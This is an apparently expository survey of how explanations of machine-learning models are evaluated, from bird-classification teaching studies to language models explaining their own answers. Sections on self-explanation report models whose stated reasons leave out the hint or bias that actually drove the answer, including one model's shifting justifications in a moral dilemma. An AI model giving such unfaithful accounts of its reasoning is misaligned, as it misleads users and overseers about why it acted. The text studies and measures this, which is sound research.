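Faithfulness tests remove or replace part of the input, and their scores depend on the replacement. Another approach is to give the explanation to a reader and measure what the reader can do afterwards. By this standard, an explanation is good if the reader learns from it, whether or not it looks realistic or convincing.

A reader can learn the task itself, or learn how the target model behaves, including its mistakes. Suppose a model has to tell cormorants from auklets in 100 photographs, 50 of each. It ignores the birds and answers "cormorant" whenever the background is water. The background is water for 45 of the cormorants and 5 of the auklets, so the model is right 90 times. One reader gets an explanation that points to the beak, which does distinguish the species, and another gets one that points to the background.

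| Explanation points to | Species identified correctly | Model's answers predicted | Model's 10 errors predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Background | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The beak explanation is excellent for a birdwatcher, but it is false as a description of the model. A developer who relied on it would expect the model to identify every cormorant on land correctly, when in fact the model gets all of them wrong. A reader using the explanation can predict the model's behavior 90% of the time, but only because the model is usually right. If the model got half the test photographs wrong, the same reader would do no better than chance.

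### Teaching people to recognise birds

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations help people learn to tell bird species apart. Each explanation highlights a region in each of two real photographs, such as the two beaks. Replacing the first bird's region with the second's pushes the model towards the second species. The participants were 26 graduate students of machine learning. In each session, a student learned two species from 9 photographs and then identified 5 more from memory. The groups differed only in the feedback they got after a wrong answer during training.

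Students who were told only that they were wrong later identified 71.1% of the birds correctly. Those who also saw a heat map of the regions most important to the model's answer reached 74.3%, and those who saw the counterfactual reached 78.8%. The counterfactual's advantage over no explanation reached only 87% confidence, and its advantage over the heat map 51%, both below the usual standard of 95%. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants. In a follow-up with 9 people who knew no machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% with no explanation.

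These swaps sometimes join mismatched parts, such as a wing and a head. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) added a penalty for such mismatches and ran a larger study, with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. The workers learned each pair from ten counterfactuals with everything outside the highlighted regions blurred. The table shows the share of birds they then identified correctly.

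| Method | Randomly chosen photographs | Photographs where the new method matched parts better |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, an earlier method | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The first column is the fair comparison, and it shows a gain of only three or four points. The researchers chose the photographs in the second column to exaggerate the difference, but that column does show how much mismatched parts can hurt a learner, at least when blurring hides the rest of the bird.

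When the search could use only one photograph of the other species, the penalty raised the share of swaps between matching parts from 8.3% to 22.0%, but it made the explanations less simple, increasing the average number of swaps needed to change the model's answer from 5.5 to 6.8. When the search could choose from several photographs, 35.3% of swaps were between matching parts, and an average of 3.9 swaps was enough to change the answer. The conflict between matching parts and simplicity therefore came from giving the generator too few candidates. The teaching study used one photograph per explanation, so it did not test whether people learn more from the improved version.

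Neither bird study asked participants to predict the model's mistakes. A mismatched swap might help with that task, since it could show that the model confuses wings with heads. Both methods also use pieces of real photographs, so their results provide little evidence about whether people learn from generated images.

A more recent teaching experiment, *Beyond Scores* (2026), gave trainee teachers software that helped them assess pupils. The group given the fullest explanations reduced its errors most from pre-test to post-test. The largest drop was on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, so these trainees probably made fewer serious misjudgements. The explanations divided each judgement into criteria that a teacher could reuse, such as whether a pupil lacked prerequisite knowledge. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, and it too concerns learning the task.

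### Explanations that give away the answer

Asking readers to predict the target model's output creates a different problem, called *leakage*. If a bank's explanation is "her income was too low", anyone can work out that the model refused the loan. The reader may predict the output correctly without learning how the model would treat other applicants.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) constructs an extreme case for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its "trivial" explanation highlights the first tenth of the words if the model's answer is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. The highlights have nothing to do with which words the model relied on, but a reader who notices the pattern can always predict the model's answer.

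They solve this by withholding explanations during the test. A student, either a person or another model, studies examples of the target model's answers with explanations, then predicts the target's answers to new inputs. The score is the share of new inputs on which the student and the target agree. The value of the explanations is the gain in score over a student who studied the same answers without them.

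Hase and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy that keeps the explanations in the test. It groups them by whether they reveal the answer by themselves, then averages the gains in the two groups. Pruthi and colleagues object that this measure is undefined if every explanation reveals the answer. If all but one do, that single example accounts for half the score.

Withholding explanations also has a drawback. The refused applicant wants to know about her own case, but a fully accurate account of it could score zero if it taught nothing about other applicants. The test also has a loophole, because an explanation that listed all the target model's internal numbers would let a student model copy the target exactly. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only forms that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using students built differently from the target. So even a test of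 learnability needs some limit on how complex explanations can be.

### What student models learn

In the main experiment, the target model classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words. The first results column shows how often a student agreed with the target after studying 1,000 reviews. The other columns show the two erasure scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for the same types of explanation.

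| Explanation | Student's agreement with target | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | – | – |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Random words | 90.6% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Attention | 93.9% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The trivial explanation made the student worse, as it should in a test that controls for leakage. LIME had the best erasure scores but did not help the student. Pruthi and colleagues say LIME scored well because it learns from reviews with missing words, and the erasure tests also delete words. GRAIL, described earlier, also did best on tests that resembled its own procedure.

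The same suspicion applies to attention, which highlights the words that the target's network weights most heavily. These students were trained to give weight to the highlighted words, which may favor attention explanations. However, attention also helped an older type of student network that has no such weights and learned by predicting which words were highlighted. After 8,000 reviews, that student agreed with the target 88.3% of the time, compared with 85.1% without explanations. The result was less clear after 4,000 reviews. Attention raised agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%, but the trivial explanations raised it to 77.4% and random words to 75.8%. The last two gains were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a second prediction task may help a weak student even when the explanations contain no useful information.

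People did not show the same benefits. Thirty online workers each studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the model's answers to 20 without them. Half the reviews were ones the model had got wrong, so workers could not predict its answers well just by judging the reviews correctly themselves. Workers who had studied attention explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random words. With ten people in each group, none of these differences was significant.

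*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) adjusts explanations until student models learn as much as possible from them. On three language and image tasks, students predicted the target significantly better than with explanations from earlier methods. The adjusted explanations were also closer to those people would give, so learnability and plausibility improved together in this case. But learnability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a student could learn to predict a risk score from race, as in Rudin's example, even if the score never used race.

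### Real images and synthetic ones

An image can also explain one small part of a network. A *feature map* is a grid of numbers that records how strongly the network detects one pattern across an image, such as stripes or a dog's ear. Researchers usually visualise it by having a program adjust an image's pixels until the feature map responds as strongly as possible. Supporters of this method argue that the resulting image can isolate exactly what the feature map detects because it does not have to look natural.

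In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared these synthetic images with ordinary photographs that produce a strong response. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images and felt more confident.

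A second experiment, with 23 people, gave a wider gap of 72% to 91%. Experts did no better than laypeople. Performance fell to about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs when participants saw one reference image instead of nine and no examples of images that produce a weak response. Extra examples therefore helped, even though they make an explanation less simple by the usual count.

Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. Realism helped the reader for that purpose, but it may not help someone trying to find out what else would trigger the feature map. The test was also deliberately easy, since each pair contained one photograph that produced an extremely strong response and one that produced an extremely weak response. An explanation that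 helps people tell these apart might not help when the responses are closer.

### Training the target for a learner

All these experiments leave the target model unchanged, but *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) uses a learner to change it. In one version, the target first learns to classify images, then produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered for each answer. The learner, a second network called the critic, has to predict the class from the heat map alone. The target then continues training, both to classify the images correctly and to produce heat maps from which the critic can predict the class.

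This also improved the erasure scores compared with ordinary training. On handwritten digits, comprehensiveness rose from −1.3 to 16.5 and sufficiency fell from 23.1 to −0.2. Both scores also improved on the three other datasets, though comprehensiveness barely changed on bird images. Accuracy on the full set of digits fell slightly, from 98.7% to 98.0%, but on chest X-rays it rose from 60.9% to 63.4%.

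The critic's task rewards leakage of the class into the heat map. A simple classifier could identify the digit from an ordinary model's heat map 12% of the time, and from the retrained model's 99.9% of the time. The heat maps could in principle have come to encode the class without showing which pixels the model uses. Stammer and colleagues rely on the combination of goals to prevent this, because the target must also keep solving the original task. The better erasure scores suggest that it does use the highlighted pixels. As with counterfactual training, though, the explanations are true of the retrained model, not the original.

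The method failed when heat maps could not show the relevant difference. In one test, each digit had its own colour during training but a random colour afterwards. A heat map highlights the same pixels whether the model relies on a digit's shape or its colour, so it gave the critic no basis for correcting a reliance on colour. Even when some of the training images lacked the misleading colours, the method reached only 46% accuracy, compared with 87% for ordinary training on the same images. But when the misleading clue was in a different place from the digit, the method raised accuracy from 64% to 79%.

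### Concepts that are hard to learn

Some explanations describe a model's answer with named concepts, for example "bathroom, because of the toilet, shower and countertop". This suggests that the model recognises the objects first and uses them to recognise the room. In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* whether the concepts are easier for a network to learn than the answers they explain.

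The concepts were mostly harder to recognise than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a 100-point scale of how well a classifier picks out the right images, the median was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. Bathrooms, a scene, scored 43.3, while the concepts "toilet" and "countertop" scored 39.9 and 12.6. For birds, the medians were 2.3 for concepts and 65.9 for species. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because the scene scores came from a whole network trained for that task, while the researchers trained only one simple layer for each concept. Still, a model is unlikely to identify bathrooms by their countertops if it cannot reliably recognise countertops.

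Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to find the concepts in photographs and used their selections to calculate which of four scenes the explanation pointed to. A fourth group saw only example images for each scene.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
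| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With 32 concepts instead of 8, people took almost three times as long and predicted the model's answers no better. The study used only photographs for which someone who applied the explanation perfectly would have predicted the model's answer, so the errors came from people misreading the images. When choosing between simple explanations and ones that covered more of the model's answers, 28% of participants preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16 and 21% preferred 32. The paper's recommended maximum of 32 therefore rests more on participants' stated preferences than on their accuracy.

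Developers can also select concepts by how well a learner picks them up. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its network and kept only those that another program could learn. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

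Four players are enough to show that people can learn something from AlphaZero's concepts, but not to estimate how much a typical expert would gain. The filter also removed concepts that were too hard to teach, so the grandmasters saw an unrepresentative sample of the concepts AlphaZero uses. In chess, the difference between learning the task and learning the model is unusually small. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so its moves can serve as the correct answers, and a player who imitates it will mostly play better chess, whereas the bird model is not a suitable standard to imitate in this way.

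### What people rate highly

Ratings are much easier to collect than evidence of learning. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 written counterfactuals on eight criteria. According to one counterfactual, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn above average. Most criteria used a scale from 1 to 6, and overall satisfaction averaged about 3.

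In a later analysis, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) found that satisfaction depended mainly on feasibility and trust. With the other ratings held constant, each additional point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. This is partly because the questions were worded similarly. The satisfaction question asked whether the scenario explained how to reach a different outcome, and the trust question asked whether the suggested changes would bring that outcome about. Participants had no model to try the changes on, so their trust ratings measured plausibility rather than validity.

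Domnich and colleagues also conclude that complexity was largely independent of the other criteria, so a more detailed explanation need not be less satisfying. But complexity had its own scale, from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and a linear analysis can miss a preference for the middle. Satisfied ratings did cluster around 0, and dissatisfied ones were more common at the extremes.

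Other experiments have measured both learning and satisfaction, with conflicting results. Van der Waa and colleagues studied a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not help people predict the correct advice. Delaney and colleagues note that people in this study also followed the app when it was wrong. Wang and Yin, by contrast, found that counterfactuals improved people's understanding of a model's decisions but did not reliably improve their confidence or trust. How people rate an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether they will learn from it.

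Delaney and colleagues suspected that researchers were rating the wrong kind of counterfactual, and asked 42 computer science students to make their own by editing 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread. The students mostly made large changes, such as turning a badly written 5 into a typical one, whereas most of the generators compared made small ones. Even the half of the students who were asked to keep their changes as small as possible edited more than those generators did. The network's average confidence in the intended digit was 0.94 for the students' versions and at most 0.66 for the generators'.

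The researchers conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical examples over ones that stay close to the original, but two features of the experiment make this less certain. The instructions asked students to help the program label the image correctly, which gave them a good reason to draw a clearer digit but is a different task from explaining the mistake to somebody. The analysis also averaged all the students' versions of each digit before comparing them with the generators' output, and an average tends to look more typical than the drawings it came from. The experiment also did not test whether another person would learn more about the network from the students' drawings than from the smaller edits.

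## Language models that explain their own answers (2018–2026)

Most of the generators described so far are separate from the model they explain. A language model can also write a *self-explanation* when a user asks for the reason behind its decision. This takes no extra software, and the reader can ask follow-up questions. But the model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by choosing likely next words, so whether they match the causes of the decision depends on what its training rewarded.

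### Imitating reasons that people wrote

The dataset e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues published in 2018, adds written explanations to a reasoning task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" contradicts "The man is asleep", and a person might explain this by writing that nobody can play the guitar while asleep. Camburu and colleagues trained models to write such an explanation before giving the answer, as Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

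This training minimises −log p(z | x), where x is the pair of sentences and z is the reason a person wrote. The formula has no term for how the model reaches its answer, which is the weakness Jacovi and Goldberg saw in such generators. Two models could both label the guitar example correctly, one by comparing the sentences and the other by answering "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains the word "asleep". Both would learn to write the same human reason. That reason would misdescribe how the second model reaches its answer, but training would penalise the true reason because no person wrote it.

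Training a model to imitate human explanations therefore rewards faithfulness only to the extent that the model reasons like people. A larger model or more human-written reasons to train on would make the second model's explanations more convincing but no more faithful. In 2019, Camburu and colleagues showed that a model could directly contradict its own explanation after an inconsequential change to its input.

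### Asking a model for its reasons

Later language models can explain their answers when asked, without a special dataset. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes three common forms of explanation. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes out its steps before the answer. It can also list the words that mattered most, or describe a counterfactual.

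Agarwal and colleagues trace the plausibility of models' self-explanations to two stages of training. Models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. The raters cannot see the computation behind an answer, so they can reward an explanation for sounding right but not for matching that computation. Agarwal and colleagues warn that pursuing plausibility may reduce faithfulness, but they infer this from how developers train models and do not measure it.

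Agarwal and colleagues argue that the use determines which property matters more, so developers should work out what each application requires instead of assuming that one property always comes first. A doctor may accept an unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis without checking it and choose the wrong treatment. In an algebra lesson, by contrast, a model might explain that it solved 2x + 5 = 15 by subtracting 5 from both sides and then halving. The pupil needs those steps to be clear and correct, and loses nothing if the network found x = 5 some other way.

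### Causes that the explanation leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced a bias into prompts and checked whether models' explanations mentioned it. They reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer always came first. This made the model more likely to choose wrong answers on new questions, and its explanations changed to support those answers. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. The model chose option B even when the options were swapped. When B was "plausible", its explanation was that throw-ins are common in football, and when B was "implausible", its explanation was that goalkeepers or defenders usually take them. Either explanation might satisfy a reader on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options.

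Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the written steps to reach it. A model whose answer does change can still have Turpin's problem, since it may rely on its written steps but leave out the hint that determined which steps it wrote.

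That same year, Chen and colleagues tested whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which they called *counterfactual simulatability*. Readers' predictions were often wrong, and they were no more accurate when the explanation was more plausible. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this design measured how accurately readers predicted with the explanation but did not compare them with readers who lacked it. They add that some questions tested knowledge the explanation had no reason to contain. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader must also know what weight the model would give for the bill.

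### Predicting a model on related records

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The target model reads a record written out as text, gives one of two possible answers and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the target's answer to another record from the dataset that differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The predictor sees the target's original answer both times, so an explanation cannot score simply by giving that answer away. The score is

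gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct guesses. If explanations raise that share from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, and the gain is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain by dataset ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. A gain of 100% was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated the highest possible gain at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, respectively.

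They also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of target model | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, though the models that wrote them had no information about the target beyond the question and its answer. Another capable model could therefore write most of what helps the predictor, perhaps because models tend to weigh features similarly. Only the remaining 2 to 4 points seem to require knowledge of the particular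 model.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although the stated principle would have kept the car on course. Such concealed social preferences do not seem typical, however. In the income data, changes to education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes to race, sex and age hardly affected it. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble expressing the relevant reasoning.

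### Experiments on unplanned behaviour

A planted hint gives researchers one known cause and one expected effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, wanted to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had arranged. Their software, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
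2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "max" and "min" apparently suggested limits that the code did not impose.

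Each edit to the prompt becomes a claim that the edit would change the model's behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A good explanation should help a reader tell true claims from false ones. This tests whether the explanation agrees with the model's outputs on edited prompts, so it measures something closer to fidelity than to faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues make no claims about the model's internal computation.

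The benchmark tested three tools that read a model's activations, including one that uses a second model to describe them in text. An AI predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually covered both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found an explicit statement of cause in the text descriptions for only 0.6% of the true claims.

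The text descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had done better without the descriptions. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score on this benchmark, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment.

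### Changing only the language of the explanation

Companies that serve customers in many languages often want explanations in English for their own staff. To isolate the effect of explaining in English, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, had models read the same non-English text and write their reasons either in its language or in English. The models also gave a label and copied out the words that served as evidence. These words stayed in the original language, so the researchers could apply the same erasure tests in both conditions. The 24 comparisons covered two models, four languages (Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali) and three tasks (the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, fact-checking and hate speech).

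Here comprehensiveness is the share of labels that change when the evidence is removed, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when only the evidence is kept, so higher is better for both. The paper approximates plausibility by an explanation's overlap with the evidence people chose, which correlated at 0.67 with ratings of how convincing the explanations were.

| Measure | Effect of explaining in English |
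|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fell in 24 of 24 comparisons |
| Sufficiency | Rose in 24 of 24 |
| Overlap with people's evidence | Rose in 16 of 24 |
| Accuracy of the labels | Changed by no more than 1 point |

The largest relative fall in comprehensiveness was in Hindi fact-checking with Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.579 to 0.101, while overlap with people's evidence rose from 0.197 to 0.243. The target model and texts were the same in both conditions, so the cause lies in how the model generates the explanation. In eight comparisons overlap also fell, so the original-language explanation was better on both measures and there was no trade-off between them. Half of these comparisons involved hate speech. In one example, the evidence for an English explanation left out the Chinese slur that had decided the label.

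The rise in sufficiency is harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues see it as a further sign of unfaithfulness, because the cited evidence now supports the answer well on its own, though the model did not need it. Higher sufficiency is usually considered an improvement. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also diverge when a text contains the same kind of evidence twice. If a post contains two insults and either is enough for the label "hate speech", an explanation that cites one of them has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness, even if the model used that insult.

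Some of the English explanations may therefore cite too little evidence rather than the wrong evidence. In a Hindi example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining. When the model explained its label in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. Its English explanation cited only the rain, and masking that did not change the label.

### Rewarding a model for naming the cause

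Since imitating people does not reward faithfulness, researchers have looked for training signals that come from the model's own behaviour. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, construct one as follows:

1. A program inserts a word or a hint into a question. For example, "Jordan stayed late at the office" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office".
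2. It compares the model's answers to the two versions. If the answer to why Jordan stayed changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the insertion was influential.
3. The model explains its new answer, and the program checks whether the explanation mentions the insertion.
4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence. Otherwise it earns 0.

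Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded explanations more likely. Half the insertions in the training data are influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would receive an average reward of only 0.5.

The final score is the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. The score was close to zero before training. After training on random words, it reached 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If a model mentions half the insertions, a correlation of 0.536 means that influence and mention agree in about 77% of cases. For hints about the answer, such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports scores of up to 0.664, and up to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. These hint scores call for some caution because the paper gives identical figures for a different training method, which only teaches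 the model to state whether an insertion changed its answer. Models trained that way still tended to leave the cause out of their explanations.

The gains carried over to new datasets much better than to new kinds of cause. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints (about 59% agreement). Training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

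Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model treated the insertion as having no influence, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention it by mistake. This makes them simpler but may remove context that a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues did not measure plausibility or any change in accuracy. They used the original model's answers to determine which insertions were influential, and training may have shifted the model's decisions to fit those labels. The reward also checks only one inserted factor, not the rest of the explanation.

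Hase and Potts use a less specific reward, which favours chains of thought from which a second model can predict the target's answer to a changed question. When a chain of thought fails this test, the target tries to rewrite it. In one setting, the changed question left out a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and a score for how well the second model detected the hint's influence rose by 35 points. In the other, the second model had to predict answers to a variety of related questions, and its accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer. The gap between the two gains is a good reason to doubt that success with planted hints means a model has become generally better at explaining itself.

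### Learning from one-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, return to imitation, but they generate the text to imitate from the model's own behaviour. A program masks each word w of an input x in turn and calculates its influence on the model's label ŷ:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

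The model learns to explain its label using the word with the most influence, in one of three styles. If it labels "I hate waking up early" as negative and "hate" has the most influence, it learns to list "hate", return the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or change "hate" to "love". To test an explanation, the researchers edit the input based on it and check whether the label changes. The table shows how often the label changed for social media posts.

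| Style | 7B model, before and after training | 13B model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| List the word | 12.0%, 30.0% | 14.0%, 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 10.2%, 27.1% | 11.0%, 20.4% |
| Change the word | 17.3%, 24.1% | 30.3%, 59.5% |

Across three tasks, including sentence pairs and news topics, the score rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training the models on correct labels alone did not have this effect.

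The scores for listing and blanking look low partly because each explanation is limited to one word. Even the explanations that the program constructed for the 7B model changed the label in only 34.2% of the posts. With only two possible labels, if masking the most influential word leaves the label unchanged, masking any other single word will too. For about two thirds of the posts, then, no one-word explanation of this kind could pass the test, however good the generator. Simplicity conflicts with the measure of faithfulness here because of how the target model uses its input, and the reader can avoid the conflict only by accepting a longer explanation.

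When the researchers allowed lists of any length, the 7B model's lists still improved with training, from 21.6% to 45.1%. Masking more words is more likely to change the label, so they also compared explanations of equal length. Only the list style improved consistently in that comparison. Lists also transferred best to tasks absent from training. After training on social media posts, the 13B model's score rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news.

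Training on one style of explanation also helped with the others. A model trained only to name the word supporting its label became better at rewriting the sentence to reverse that label. This suggests it had learned something about which words matter, not just a format.

The loss of accuracy may be substantial. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop, but their appendix appears to show that accuracy on news topics fell after training on lists, from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. Accuracy on social media posts rose for both models. If those figures are right, the improved explanations of news labels describe a considerably worse classifier. The study did not test whether people could learn more from the explanations.

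### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. They trained two models on about 37,000 and 40,000 yes-or-no questions. For each question, the model reads one of its own conversations and says whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In the "opinion" test, a user states a view about who is at fault in a personal dispute. In the "exam" test, the hint points to one answer of a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracies calculated from the paper's error rates, including those of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations.

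| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam | 59% | 72% | 80% |

This is better evidence of a general skill than earlier work provides, because the training examples came from everyday conversations. But Opus, an outside observer, did better than the trained models in three of the four tests. On new claims about everyday behaviour, they did about equally well.

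To test whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then repeated the test with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for self-explanations, but the outside models in their study had not been trained on the target's behaviour. A model may start with a small advantage from familiarity with its own habits, which another model can make up by training on enough examples. Karvonen and colleagues suggest instead that, because their data was varied, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and that any privileged knowledge would help only after that.

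Predicting yes or no is much easier than writing a useful explanation. The researchers also trained models to write out the causes that CHIVE had found, along with the experiments supporting them. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to a hint rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model's did not improve. On everyday behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. This training rewards a model for reproducing an investigator's report, so a model can learn the report's style without learning which causes are real. Training on e-SNLI has the same problem, although here experiments support the text that the model imitates.

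Ordinary training on yes-or-no answers weakened the smaller model's ability to reason at length before answering. In a further run, Karvonen and colleagues penalised changes in the model's responses to general conversation. The model kept that ability and otherwise behaved almost exactly as before, so its predictions still described nearly the same model. The penalty did not make the predictions more accurate.

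### Acting on explanations that may be false

Some researchers think the debate focuses too much on faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-explanations can help people make decisions even when their faithfulness is doubtful.

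They also criticise the tests because a language model can give different answers to the same input, react to a missing comma, or answer from background knowledge when the relevant words are masked. These objections are fairly serious for the erasure scores of Banerjee and colleagues and Doi and colleagues, but less so for the CHIVE benchmark, which samples 30 answers to each version of a prompt and counts an edit as influential only if it has a large effect.

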